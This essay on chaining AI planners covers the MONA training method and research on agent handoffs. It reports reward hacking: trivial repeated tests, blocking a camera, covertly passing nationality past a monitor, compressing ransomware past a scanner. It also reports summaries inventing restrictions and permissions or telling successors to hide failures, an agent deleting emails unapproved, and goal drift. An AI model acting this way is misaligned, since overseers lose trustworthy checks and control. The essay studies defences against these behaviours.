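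The planners gain more influence when the reviewer can't tell good plans apart. Suppose that each quarter the reviewer would accept any of four plans equally readily, and the planner submits one of them. The reviewer's approval may keep the programme away from every disaster the reviewer can foresee, but the planner chooses among the four. Over 32 quarters, the planners choose one programme from about 18 billion billion that the reviewer would have approved.

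A company could test whether the reviewer or the planners are steering by changing one at a time in simulated programmes. It could first keep the planners and give the reviewer a different aim, such as a cheap drug for poor countries instead of early revenue. Then it could keep the reviewer and replace the planners with models from another developer. The human is steering if the outcomes follow the reviewer's aim, but if they change with the model, the planners are doing much of the steering, whatever the approval records show. Competing planners of the kind Drexler proposes would help here, because one model may propose options that another omits, unless they all omit the same ones.

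## Experiments on short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Ngo and Shah had no experiments to settle their argument about approval. In January 2025, a Google DeepMind team with Shah as senior author published some in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The team trained agents on the immediate reward for each action plus a forecast of how useful the action would be later.

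They targeted *multi-step reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in an unintended way that needs at least two steps working together. In the drug programme, a planner might switch to a less sensitive liver test in quarter 5 and report excellent liver results in quarter 6. A reviewer could approve both steps, because the switch saves money and the results are genuine readings. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. The authors wanted a method that would work even when nobody notices the hacking.

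### What the agent maximizes

At step i, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of r(i), the reward for that step, and all later rewards. A MONA agent maximizes only

rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. This is the sum that made the planner take B over A in the earlier example, with 1 now and a forecast of 10 later. Nothing that happens after step i enters it. If the weaker liver test leads to a better report in quarter 6, ordinary training passes some of the credit back to the switch. MONA training gives the switch only its quarter 5 score, and the reviewer will score it highly only if a less sensitive test looks like a good idea.

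Developers choose separately what to base feedback on and how far back training passes credit. Process-based feedback is based on how the agent did the work, and outcome-based feedback is based on what happened afterwards. A developer can score every step on its process and still let later scores flow back to earlier steps. In the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent got exactly the same feedback at each step, and only the backward flow of credit differed.

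Companies already use something close to MONA when they have people rate a chatbot's single replies and train it to make highly rated replies more likely. The difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning matters more for agents that act many times before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded.

### What the theorem covers

Theorem 3.1 of the paper identifies which parts of the future a MONA agent has an incentive to control, meaning that it could score better by controlling them. The theorem relies on a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision or event to whatever it directly affects. Earlier work had shown that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to part of the agent's score.

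Let a(i) be the action at step i and s(i) the situation it brings about. For an ordinary agent, the diagram contains the path

a(i) → s(i) → s(i+1) → … → s(j) → r(j)

for every later step j. Each later reward is part of the score, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and every later reward. For a MONA agent, only two paths reach the score: a(i) → s(i) → rᴵ(i) and a(i) → s(i) → rᴬ(i). The action still affects later situations, but no arrow leads from them back to the score for step i. The agent therefore has an incentive to control s(i), rᴵ(i) and rᴬ(i), and nothing after them.

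The planner in quarter 5 therefore has an incentive to influence the state of things at the end of that quarter and the reviewer's opinion of its plan, but no incentive to prepare flattering results for quarter 6.

The proof takes only a few lines because most of the argument is in the diagram, which assumes that the reviewer gives approval without waiting to see how things turn out. If the reviewer does wait, an arrow runs from later situations to the approval, which restores the long paths. Even when the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to win approval by any means available within the step, including misleading the reviewer, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

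The theorem does not settle Ngo's objection either. The paper also proves that a MONA agent with ideal approval acts optimally over the whole task, as Bellman's equation implies. The theorem rules out only an incentive to pursue later rewards by a route the approval does not already favour.

### Writing tests, then code

In one experiment, an agent helps set the standard for its own work. The agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models. It first reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then reads the problem and its tests, and writes the program.

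A frozen copy of the same model grades the tests, but it never checks whether they cover the problem. A test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. The program's score is the share of the agent's tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The average test score counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

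That omission makes a two-step hack possible. Ten copies of one easy, correct test can earn full marks, and a program can then pass them all without solving the problem. The test grades serve as the approval in this setup, since good tests only indirectly help produce correct code, and the grades are deliberately incomplete.

The team trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. The ordinary agents scored higher on the measure they trained on, but the MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither kind of agent had written.

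The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent had stopped making most of their obvious mistakes. But on a problem that required capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent's tests already contained nothing longer than a single word, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences and a string containing only a space. By about 500 steps, an ordinary agent given a number-sorting problem wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program used Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that returned a constant.

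The authors suspect that the penalty for long code encouraged this. Leaving out the sorting saves eight characters, worth 0.016 points, and has no downside if the agent has chosen tests that need no sorting.

Both kinds of agent tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA agent did not avoid them merely because it never came across one. The training prompt makes it harder to tell how much the MONA agent learned, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve problems like these, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Some of the MONA agent's progress may therefore come from recovering skills the model already had. The researchers think the prompt also affected exploration in subtle ways.

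The other reason is that the MONA agent's more varied tests probably came from habits the model already had, since the grader gave no credit for variety. Ordinary training gradually removed those habits, but MONA training did not. This approval would not have helped a model that wrote narrow tests from the start.

MONA also did not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. While writing the program, an agent can check for each test input and return the expected answer, and some agents did this with a long series of if-statements. In the final version of the task, the length penalty in the reward, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to use this trick.

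The paper reports similar results for a loan application task, in which ordinary training taught the model to pass on an applicant's nationality in disguise. A third task was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford more than the other in exactly half of them. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents did try ways of colluding, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Since the agents never settled on the hack under ordinary training, the task could not show whether MONA prevents it. That result would have been useful for evaluating chains, because this was the only task in which separate agents had to cooperate.

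### Blocking the camera

The test-writing task has only two steps. To study longer sequences, the team used Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The intended task is to push just one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole's row and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. It can push both boxes into the hole if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them.

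A long-range agent has an incentive to use the hack. Even if the hack took all 50 moves, it would earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1.

The researchers built the approval from an ideal reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each later box. They worked out the best behaviour under that reward and used its value function as the approval. To imitate an unreliable overseer, they added random noise with standard deviation ε. They then varied the optimization horizon from 1 to 50 steps.

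With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. With noisier approval, short-horizon agents failed at the task more often, so the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, the team could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

When the team removed the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9). Noise of that size is nearly as large as the reward for a box, so the approved moves were often random. For a company running a chain, this suggests that forecasts from a reviewer with poor judgement can be worse for safety than no forecasts, although the planners would achieve less without them.

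In another variation, the researchers used four partly transparent boxes, so that blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. When the hack needed more boxes, the horizon could be longer without the agent finding it. Designers of a real system won't know how many steps the shortest serious hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

These results come from a method that stores values for every situation in a table, which is possible only for very small problems. The team repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted the final rates from the team's released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

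MONA could have produced those rates either by removing the incentive to hack or by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. To find out which, Farquhar and colleagues started another run from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as training from scratch had taken. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as the theorem suggests, but weaker evidence about how well it would work in practice, because the approval came from people who had already computed the right behaviour for every board position.

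### Horizons between one step and all of them

Developers can also let training count real rewards for a few steps before it relies on the forecast. In the paper's M-step version, the agent maximizes the expected value of

rᴵ(i) + γrᴵ(i+1) + … + γ^M rᴵ(i+M) + rᴬ(i+M+1)

This has the same form as model predictive control, with the overseer's approval as the terminal value. Most of the foresight comes from the overseer when M is small, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning when M covers the whole task.

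This formula counts approval once, at the end of the window, but in the gridworld experiments the researchers added it to the reward at every step and then optimized over the window. The results for intermediate horizons therefore come from a slightly different rule.

When the training window is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can also affect the planner's behaviour indirectly. Suppose the company trains its planner on two quarters of reward at a time. The score for the quarter 5 plan then includes the reward in quarter 6, which depends on what the planner does in that quarter. But training has also shaped that behaviour to increase the reward in quarter 7, and so on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than optimizing for the whole future, but describe the effect as hard to predict.

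A longer horizon does not always bring a higher reward. In a small decision problem from the paper, a one-step agent happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while a two-step agent pursues a nearer reward and ends up on a path worth −91. Luck can also make an agent less safe. An agent that looks M steps ahead can still carry out a longer hack if preparing for it happens to score well within M steps. The authors consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because long schemes that look good but are actually bad should be hard to find by accident.

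The length of each step matters as much as the number of steps. The authors advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. A three-month step in a drug programme may fail on both counts, since a planner could order a flawed study and write up its results in that time. MONA treats both actions as part of one step and offers no protection within it.

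### Six ways to build the approval

The approval may come from a hand-written rule, a model of human preferences, an AI grader or a person who first reads the agent's explanation. A team could spend months studying whether one action was wise, because training doesn't have to happen in real time. But the approval must not depend on evidence of what actually happened after the action.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods roughly from safest to least safe. Here is how each one applies to the drug programme.

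| Source of the approval | In the drug programme | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer predicts the outcome if they finished the task themselves | "Would this plan help me run the remaining quarters?" | Good plans fail if the reviewer could not complete them |
| The reviewer predicts the outcome if the agent carries on | "Would this plan help the later planners?" | The reviewer misjudges a plan or believes a misleading account of it |
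| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A research team or prediction market estimates the chance of success | The predictor foresees a successful hack and nobody tells the reviewer |
| The reviewer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The reviewer runs the later quarters and uses the result as the score | The plan nudges the reviewer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | AI planners run the later quarters in a model of the programme | The agent learns any hack that also works in the simulator |
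| The agent finishes the real task | The company waits for the regulator's decision, then works out the credit for each plan | The method has become ordinary reinforcement learning |

The experiments mostly used the kind of approval in the second row, which the authors expect to be the right choice in many cases. It is easier for reviewers to give than the kind in the first row, because people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have written or carried out.

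A reviewer who relies on a prediction market instead of their own judgment may reward a harmful plan, because traders earn money by predicting the result correctly, whatever the reason for it. If traders notice that a plan will get a drug approved by hiding a side effect, they bid up its price. The reviewer sees the high forecast and rewards the plan without learning why it was likely to succeed.

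In the loan task, the team tested one of the methods further down the table by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case and using the resulting score as the approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy, and multi-step hacking returned even though the optimization was still short-sighted. The same danger arises if the company rescores its quarter 5 plan in quarter 8.

The rule against using consequences can be relaxed somewhat. Replying to a reader who asked how MONA would work for an agent that operates a computer, Shah recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this was safe and would prevent a lot of silly mistakes. He also expected the agent to recover from the mistakes that remained. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table,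 the next approved action is to go back. But many steps in a drug programme, such as giving a volunteer a dose, can't be undone.

### Learning the approval from examples

An exact value function can supply the approval in a grid of sixteen squares, but nobody has one for a real project, so Heath replaced it with approval learned from data. Two simple statistical models took the time, the situation and the action as inputs. One estimated the probability that the agent was on course for the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was on course for the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second, so an action with estimates of 0.7 and 0.2 would receive 0.5.

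In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Its average return under the ideal reward was −0.363. An agent that wandered for all 50 moves without scoring would get −0.5.

Heath attributes the absence of hacking to undertraining. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the originals, and most used a single random seed. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely push a box into a hole will rarely manage to block a camera first, and that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. The absence of hacking is therefore not evidence that learned approval is safe. A useful check would be to train an ordinary agent for the same number of steps and see whether it hacks.

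Another difficulty is that the second statistical model needs examples that somebody has labelled as hacks to learn what a hack looks like. MONA's main advantage was that it should work even when nobody can recognize the hack. An approval model that depends on such labels loses part of that advantage, and one that learns from how past episodes ended is further down the table.

### What it costs and whether anyone needs it

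Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. Those systems did little serious multi-step reward hacking, and developers could still catch and correct most of it. An agent trained with MONA does not optimize its total reward, so it will usually collect less of it and will miss good strategies that no overseer would have approved, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

The researchers expected the balance to change as systems became more capable. In one of their examples, an agent learning to make money with a computer discovers that it can send people ransomware. A scanner checks its outgoing code and catches the ransomware. Ordinary training against the scanner may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, which makes the problem harder to see. A MONA agent gets no extra approval for compressing the code, even if the overseer has never thought about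 compression, so it has no reason to learn the trick. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

But training might still give a model a lasting tendency to pursue long schemes, even if it was never rewarded for one. Such a model could use one approved step to commit its later steps, just as a supply contract signed in quarter 4 can commit a company in quarter 20. The MONA paper credits Ngo's 2020 essay for this concern. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval itself. The report also says that most methods for limiting optimization had not been tested on frontier systems, and names MONA as the exception. This is generous, because MONA's tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash covered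 only two-step tasks.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, raised the sharpest doubt in forum discussions after publication. He thought it obvious that developers who saw harm from long-range optimization would shorten the horizon even without the paper. He therefore thought the experiments mattered mainly where the harm was invisible, and he saw little reason for a company to accept worse performance in those cases. For the AI systems that companies would use to speed up safety research, he preferred to put the same effort into using weaker models where possible and containing the stronger ones. He said he would change his mind if MONA reduced performance only very slightly and there was decent evidence of invisible hacks with catastrophic consequences.

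Shah answered that a company might measure the benefit without knowing its cause. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. Bugs turn up months later, and everyone blames the difficulty of anticipating everything. If the company also tried a MONA agent, it might find that the agent's code caused fewer bugs and adopt it for that reason. Roger found this at least plausible. But somebody would have to run the comparison, and Shah expected a company's first attempt to go badly because it would not yet know how to supply good approval. He called how to supply it by far the biggest open question about the method, and thought nobody had yet tried to answer it.

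His point is a good argument for starting early, but it also shows how much the published results leave out. A language model or a formula supplied the approval in every experiment, and no human reviewed anything. One of the authors said the team had tried more realistic settings, but multi-step reinforcement learning on language models was very hard to get working at the time, even without MONA. The core team then moved on to other projects and hoped others would take up the longer tasks, but Heath's follow-up used the same sixteen-square grid.

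## What the material passed between steps carries

Short-horizon training changes what a planner gains by influencing later quarters, but the planner still influences them, because each quarter starts from the material the last one left behind. If that material suggests a direction for the programme, the next planner may follow it, even though nobody trained the earlier planner to set a direction.

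In the drug programme, the handoff has five channels. Each can carry things the company wants as well as things it doesn't.

| Channel | Facts | A plan someone approved | A goal no one approved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and summaries | Three of 40 volunteers had raised liver enzymes | The second dosing study | "Keep the current supplier until the large trial" | A dose copied wrongly from a table |
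| Plan files | The budget left for the year | The schedule for next quarter | A milestone for quarter 20 that a planner added | A deadline based on a bad forecast |
| Code and other products | A database of test results | The agreed statistical analysis | A program that ranks compounds by how fast a regulator might pass them | A bug that drops some volunteers |
| Changes in the world | Tablets in a warehouse | A signed contract for a study | A supplier the company can no longer do without | A contaminated batch |
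| The reviewer's memory | A complaint from a call that nobody minuted | The reason for rejecting an earlier plan | A liking for whatever planners have long presented as safe | A misremembered result |

Notes are the easiest channel to control, because a company can limit their length or have someone rewrite them. Changes in the world, such as a signed supply contract, last longest. The reviewer's memory doesn't pass through the planners' files, so the reviewer can use it to correct them, although much of it comes from reports that planners wrote.

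### From quarter 11 to quarter 12

By the end of quarter 11, the planner has worked through perhaps 2,000 pages of test results, emails and its own drafts. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*, so the next planner can't start with all of those pages. The quarter 11 planner instead writes a three-page summary that records the liver readings, the half-built tablet line and the second dosing study that the reviewer approved.

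The planner also writes that any change of supplier needs the finance department's approval. It inferred this rule from an email in which an accountant asked to see a quotation; nobody at the company had made it. Under "next steps", it recommends keeping the current supplier so that the tablet line is ready for the large trial in year five.

The reviewer reads the summary alongside the quarter's results, remembers that two volunteers complained of nausea, and asks for an extra blood test. The liver readings take up most of the meeting. Nobody questions the line about finance, because it sounds like something the finance team would want.

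The quarter 12 planner receives the company's original instructions, the summary and the files. It writes four plans, all of which keep the current supplier, because switching would mean waiting for a consent that the planner treats as required and paying a penalty for leaving the contract early. The reviewer picks the best of the four, so the current supplier becomes part of an approved plan.

The handoff carried the facts and the approved study, but also an invented rule and a preference about year five that nobody had decided on. This happened even though the reviewer read all of it and neither planner stood to gain anything after its own quarter ended.

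Software agents already hand over work in a similar way. When an agent's context is nearly full, the program running it requests a summary, discards most of the earlier text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. It cuts the text by 90–99%, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

### The leak argument

The worry about handoffs can be set out as three premises.

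1. A long project needs information to cross from one step to the next.
2. Information rich enough to continue the work also reveals where the work is heading.
3. A capable planner that sees the direction will extend it.

If all of these are true, a chain pursues a distant outcome however short each planner's horizon is. The company wants a drug in year eight, so this is not a fault in itself. It becomes an objection to chaining when a direction passed between steps, such as the choice of supplier, is one that no human approved and the reviewer can't tell it from the approved ones.

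### How much has to cross

Agents do badly when too little information passes from one step to the next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares the company's coding agents to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. When Anthropic asked agents to build a copy of its chat website, they tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context partway through a feature. The next agent had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic application working again. Later in a project, an agent would see that much already worked and declare the job done.

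To address this, Anthropic had the first session write a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. Each later session read the progress file, did a limited piece of work and updated the record. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation recommends the same pattern, with the rule that an agent should mark a feature complete only after testing it end to end.

The record has to include failures. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude spent a few days writing software that predicts the statistics of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude's progress file listed which approaches had failed and why, so that later sessions wouldn't repeat them. A drug planner that doesn't know which compounds failed has the same problem, and each repeated failure costs much more.

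Information does have to pass between steps, but less of it has to be in the notes than one might expect. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks lasting hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program by observing how it behaves. They varied how soon compaction took place. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run at the earliest setting and no more than about two at the latest.

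More frequent summaries made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the most frequent summaries and about 0.60 with less frequent ones. The researchers attribute the generally small effect to the goal staying fixed and the agent's work staying on disk, where the agent can reread it. They tested only three papers, with two runs of each set-up, so they could have missed small effects.

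The same explanation suggests that a company probably can't block unwanted directions by shortening the notes. Even if the notes are cut to one page, the next planner can still read the analysis code, the budget and the supplier's contract, which contain most of the information in the notes about the programme's direction.

### What the handoff reveals, and what it loses

In present practice, developers deliberately pass the direction from one step to the next, so nobody has to infer it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction instruction used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The summary must include key decisions, constraints and "clear next steps" for another model that will resume the task. In the *RECAP* (2026) training method, each successor also gets the original task, the latest action and its result. Anthropic's list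 of 200 features gives the direction by describing the finished product.

A company could withhold the direction from some steps. For example, a laboratory system can test tablets for purity without being given the plan for year eight. But a planner has to choose between experiments, and the value of an experiment depends on its purpose. Even if the company deleted every mention of the goal, a planner would soon infer it from the dosed volunteers and half-built tablet line. The premise that a rich handoff reveals the direction therefore holds for planners, but less so for the systems and staff who carry out their plans.

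However, summaries lose some kinds of information more often than others. One of Salle and colleagues' tasks had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

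*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a case in which a summary left out a user's condition and redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

These results suggest that the goal survives the handoffs but the limits on how to pursue it are gradually lost. A planner in quarter 20 might know exactly which drug the company wants approved but have no record that in quarter 3 the reviewer ruled out a certain way of recruiting volunteers. This problem differs from the one in the leak argument, which assumes that a direction gets through when the company doesn't want it to.

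Summaries also sometimes include rules and permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small, freely downloadable models office and coding tasks with a ledger of what each agent was allowed to do. At a set point, the agent wrote a summary, and a successor continued with only that summary and some general instructions. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries on new tasks contained an invented restriction, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a false permission. The true rates could be higher, because a simple program selected which summaries to check and may have missed some that contained errors.

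In one case, a manager approved renaming a file and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still contained the approval. Chu ran the successor four times from the same starting point, and it renamed the file in two of the runs. It never renamed the file when neutral filler replaced the false statement of approval.

Removing false permissions cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs across two sets of such cases, although Chu decided to combine the sets only after seeing the results. The reduction was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Invented restrictions had a less certain effect. In the test Chu planned in advance, successors asked for needless confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the edited one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

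Larger models have done similar things. Chu cites reports from OpenAI about summaries that its models wrote during training. In one case, a successor followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading during training later reduced the rate. An instruction to invent missing data is a clear example of an unapproved aim in a handoff, and in a drug programme the invented data could end up in a toxicology report.

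### Whether the next planner extends the direction

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. In the most relevant tests, a language model managed a portfolio with the goal of minimizing the emissions of the companies in it. The model was instructed to pursue profit first, until it passed a set target, and then return to minimizing emissions.

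All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64.

The researchers looked for the cause of the drift by changing the models' context. Meaningless filler produced much less drift than the same length of real profit-seeking, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The models seem to have been imitating the pattern of what came before. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

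They also had one model continue from another's record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs of its own, but it sometimes did after taking over from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude. Most individual differences were again not significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models and got a clearer result. The agent's goal was profit, but emails and news articles pressed it to care about emissions instead. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds. The researchers then gave the newer models a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them continue for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, now drifted too. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, but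 only GPT-5.1 was reliable across all the tests.

The inherited portfolio caused part of the problem. After taking over from an agent that had spent a long time buying low-emission shares, many of the models correctly put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the old holdings. Arike and colleagues had found the same asymmetry. An old holding, like the tablet supplier's contract, is a change in the world that keeps the earlier direction in force until someone undoes it.

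The drift was much weaker in a second simulation, in which agents ordered a queue of hospital patients. The researchers suspect that the simpler task made it easier to return to the assigned goal.

These experiments count against the premise that a capable planner will extend whatever direction it sees. The more capable models were often better at noticing that the record had gone wrong, and models have improved a great deal since. But the models' instructions always included the assigned goal, which contradicted the record. The company's instructions to the quarter 12 planner don't mention suppliers. A planner that keeps the supplier isn't disobeying anyone, and greater capability would not necessarily make it stop. On the other hand, the models in these experiments received whole transcripts of behaviour, and a three-page summary would give them far less to imitate.

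In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, the same model worked towards profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. If a company changes its aims at a checkpoint, editing the instructions may not be enough to redirect the planner while the old record is still in its context.

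### Errors that breed errors

Mistakes can also spread through the material passed between steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them think before answering reduced it.

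The advice to record failures can largely be followed without passing on the raw record of an agent's mistakes, if the handoff states that an approach failed and why. An engineer at Anthropic reports good results from clearing an agent's context and starting a new agent from a structured handoff. This stopped agents from losing track of the task, or from finishing early because they thought they were running out of context. It worked only if the handoff contained enough for the new agent to continue.

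A fresh start doesn't fix a mistake in the plan. The same engineer had one agent expand a request of a few sentences into a full specification for other agents to build, and told it to avoid detailed technical decisions, since a wrong one would spread into everything built afterwards. In a drug programme, an early error about how the body absorbs the compound could likewise pass through dosing, tablet design and trial size, because each planner would treat it as an established fact.

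### Can someone just read the plan?

Drexler's reply to the leak argument is that other systems have to carry out an open agency's plan, so the text has to make sense to them, and usually to people as well. A single agent may keep its plan inside itself, where no one can read it. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that are poorly explained.

This reply is strong where a company can check the text against a record. Anyone who had compared the summary in Chu's example with the manager's messages would have noticed that the approval was no longer in effect. A reviewer who asked the quarter 11 planner where the finance rule came from would have received little more than an accountant's email. But the company has to assign someone to make these checks, because agents often pass summaries to their successors without any person reading them. The checks also have to be prompt, because rejecting the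 next plan doesn't cancel a contract that someone signed under the last one.

The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows a further limit, that a text can affect a later decision through something it never mentions. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash read a loan application and wrote down the factors that mattered. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only those notes. A separate model read the notes and deducted points for any discussion of the applicant's nationality, however indirect. The agent's written instructions didn't forbid it to mention nationality.

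The team had deliberately set up training so that the answer counted as correct always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

Under ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4, although the monitor penalized almost nothing. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The agent's score fell sharply, so information about nationality had passed from the notes to the decision. Under MONA, which scores the notes without regard to the later decision, the agent reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality had no effect.

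The penalty doesn't seem to explain the result. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned points for discussing nationality, and the outcome was much the same.

MONA no longer kept nationality out of the material passed between steps when the team based approval on the decisions of a frozen model, one that had stopped learning. The writer had learned to influence the frozen model, even though that model had never been trained to cooperate with it.

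The team also looked at how the reader's training contributed. They took notes that the ordinary agent wrote at different stages of training and gave them to a frozen model. With notes from early in training, the frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much as the agent's own. Later the agent earned more, which suggests that its writing and reading had adapted to each other.

The agent could have passed on nationality in its notes under both kinds of training, but it did so only when training rewarded the notes for the decision that followed. To judge how much influence a handoff will have, a company therefore needs to know how developers scored the planner that wrote it, as well as the handoff's length and wording. Replacing the planner every quarter may not help if training has already taught it to write notes that influence its successors. However, the experiment had only two steps,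 and the agent had trained with the same frozen model used in the test. A planner from a different developer might have reacted differently.

### Sixty-four bits against several thousand

Another way to compare the reviewer with the handoff is by size. Information theory measures a choice in bits, and a choice among four equally likely options supplies 2 bits. A reviewer who approves one of four plans for each of the 32 quarters therefore supplies

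32 × log₂ 4 = 64 bits

over the whole programme. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character once a reader has enough of the preceding text. A 1,000-word note has about 6,000 characters, including spaces, so it holds roughly 3,600 to 7,800 bits. A single note can therefore hold 50 to 120 times as much as all the reviewer's choices together.

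Real reviewers can narrow the gap by rewriting a plan or adding a page of comments, which contributes thousands of bits. A reviewer who only picks from a list contributes very little of the detail in the programme, and one who nearly always takes the first option supplies far fewer than 64 bits. The rest of the detail comes from the planners, the staff and the results of experiments.

Bits measure how many different messages a channel could have carried, regardless of the effect of the one it did carry, so the note doesn't necessarily have a hundred times as much influence. The reviewer can end the programme with 1 bit, while several thousand bits of batch numbers may change nothing. In the loan task, an applicant's nationality also carried at most 1 useful bit, which was whether the biased data favoured accepting or rejecting that person. That bit raised the best possible average from 0.4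 to 1.

A better measure of influence is how much later decisions change when someone changes the message. Chu's replays work this way, and so do tests that change the nationality on a loan application. A company could do the same in simulation by replacing one sentence of the quarter 11 summary with filler, running quarter 12 several times with each version, and comparing the plans. If every plan drops the supplier when the sentence about finance is replaced, that sentence caused the choice of supplier, even though it is only about twenty words long.

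### Passing on less

A company worried about leaks could pass less material between steps, but the effect on performance is hard to predict. When Salle and colleagues deleted the models' earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's was unaffected. Saving the complete history in a file that the agent could consult did not improve any model's score, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

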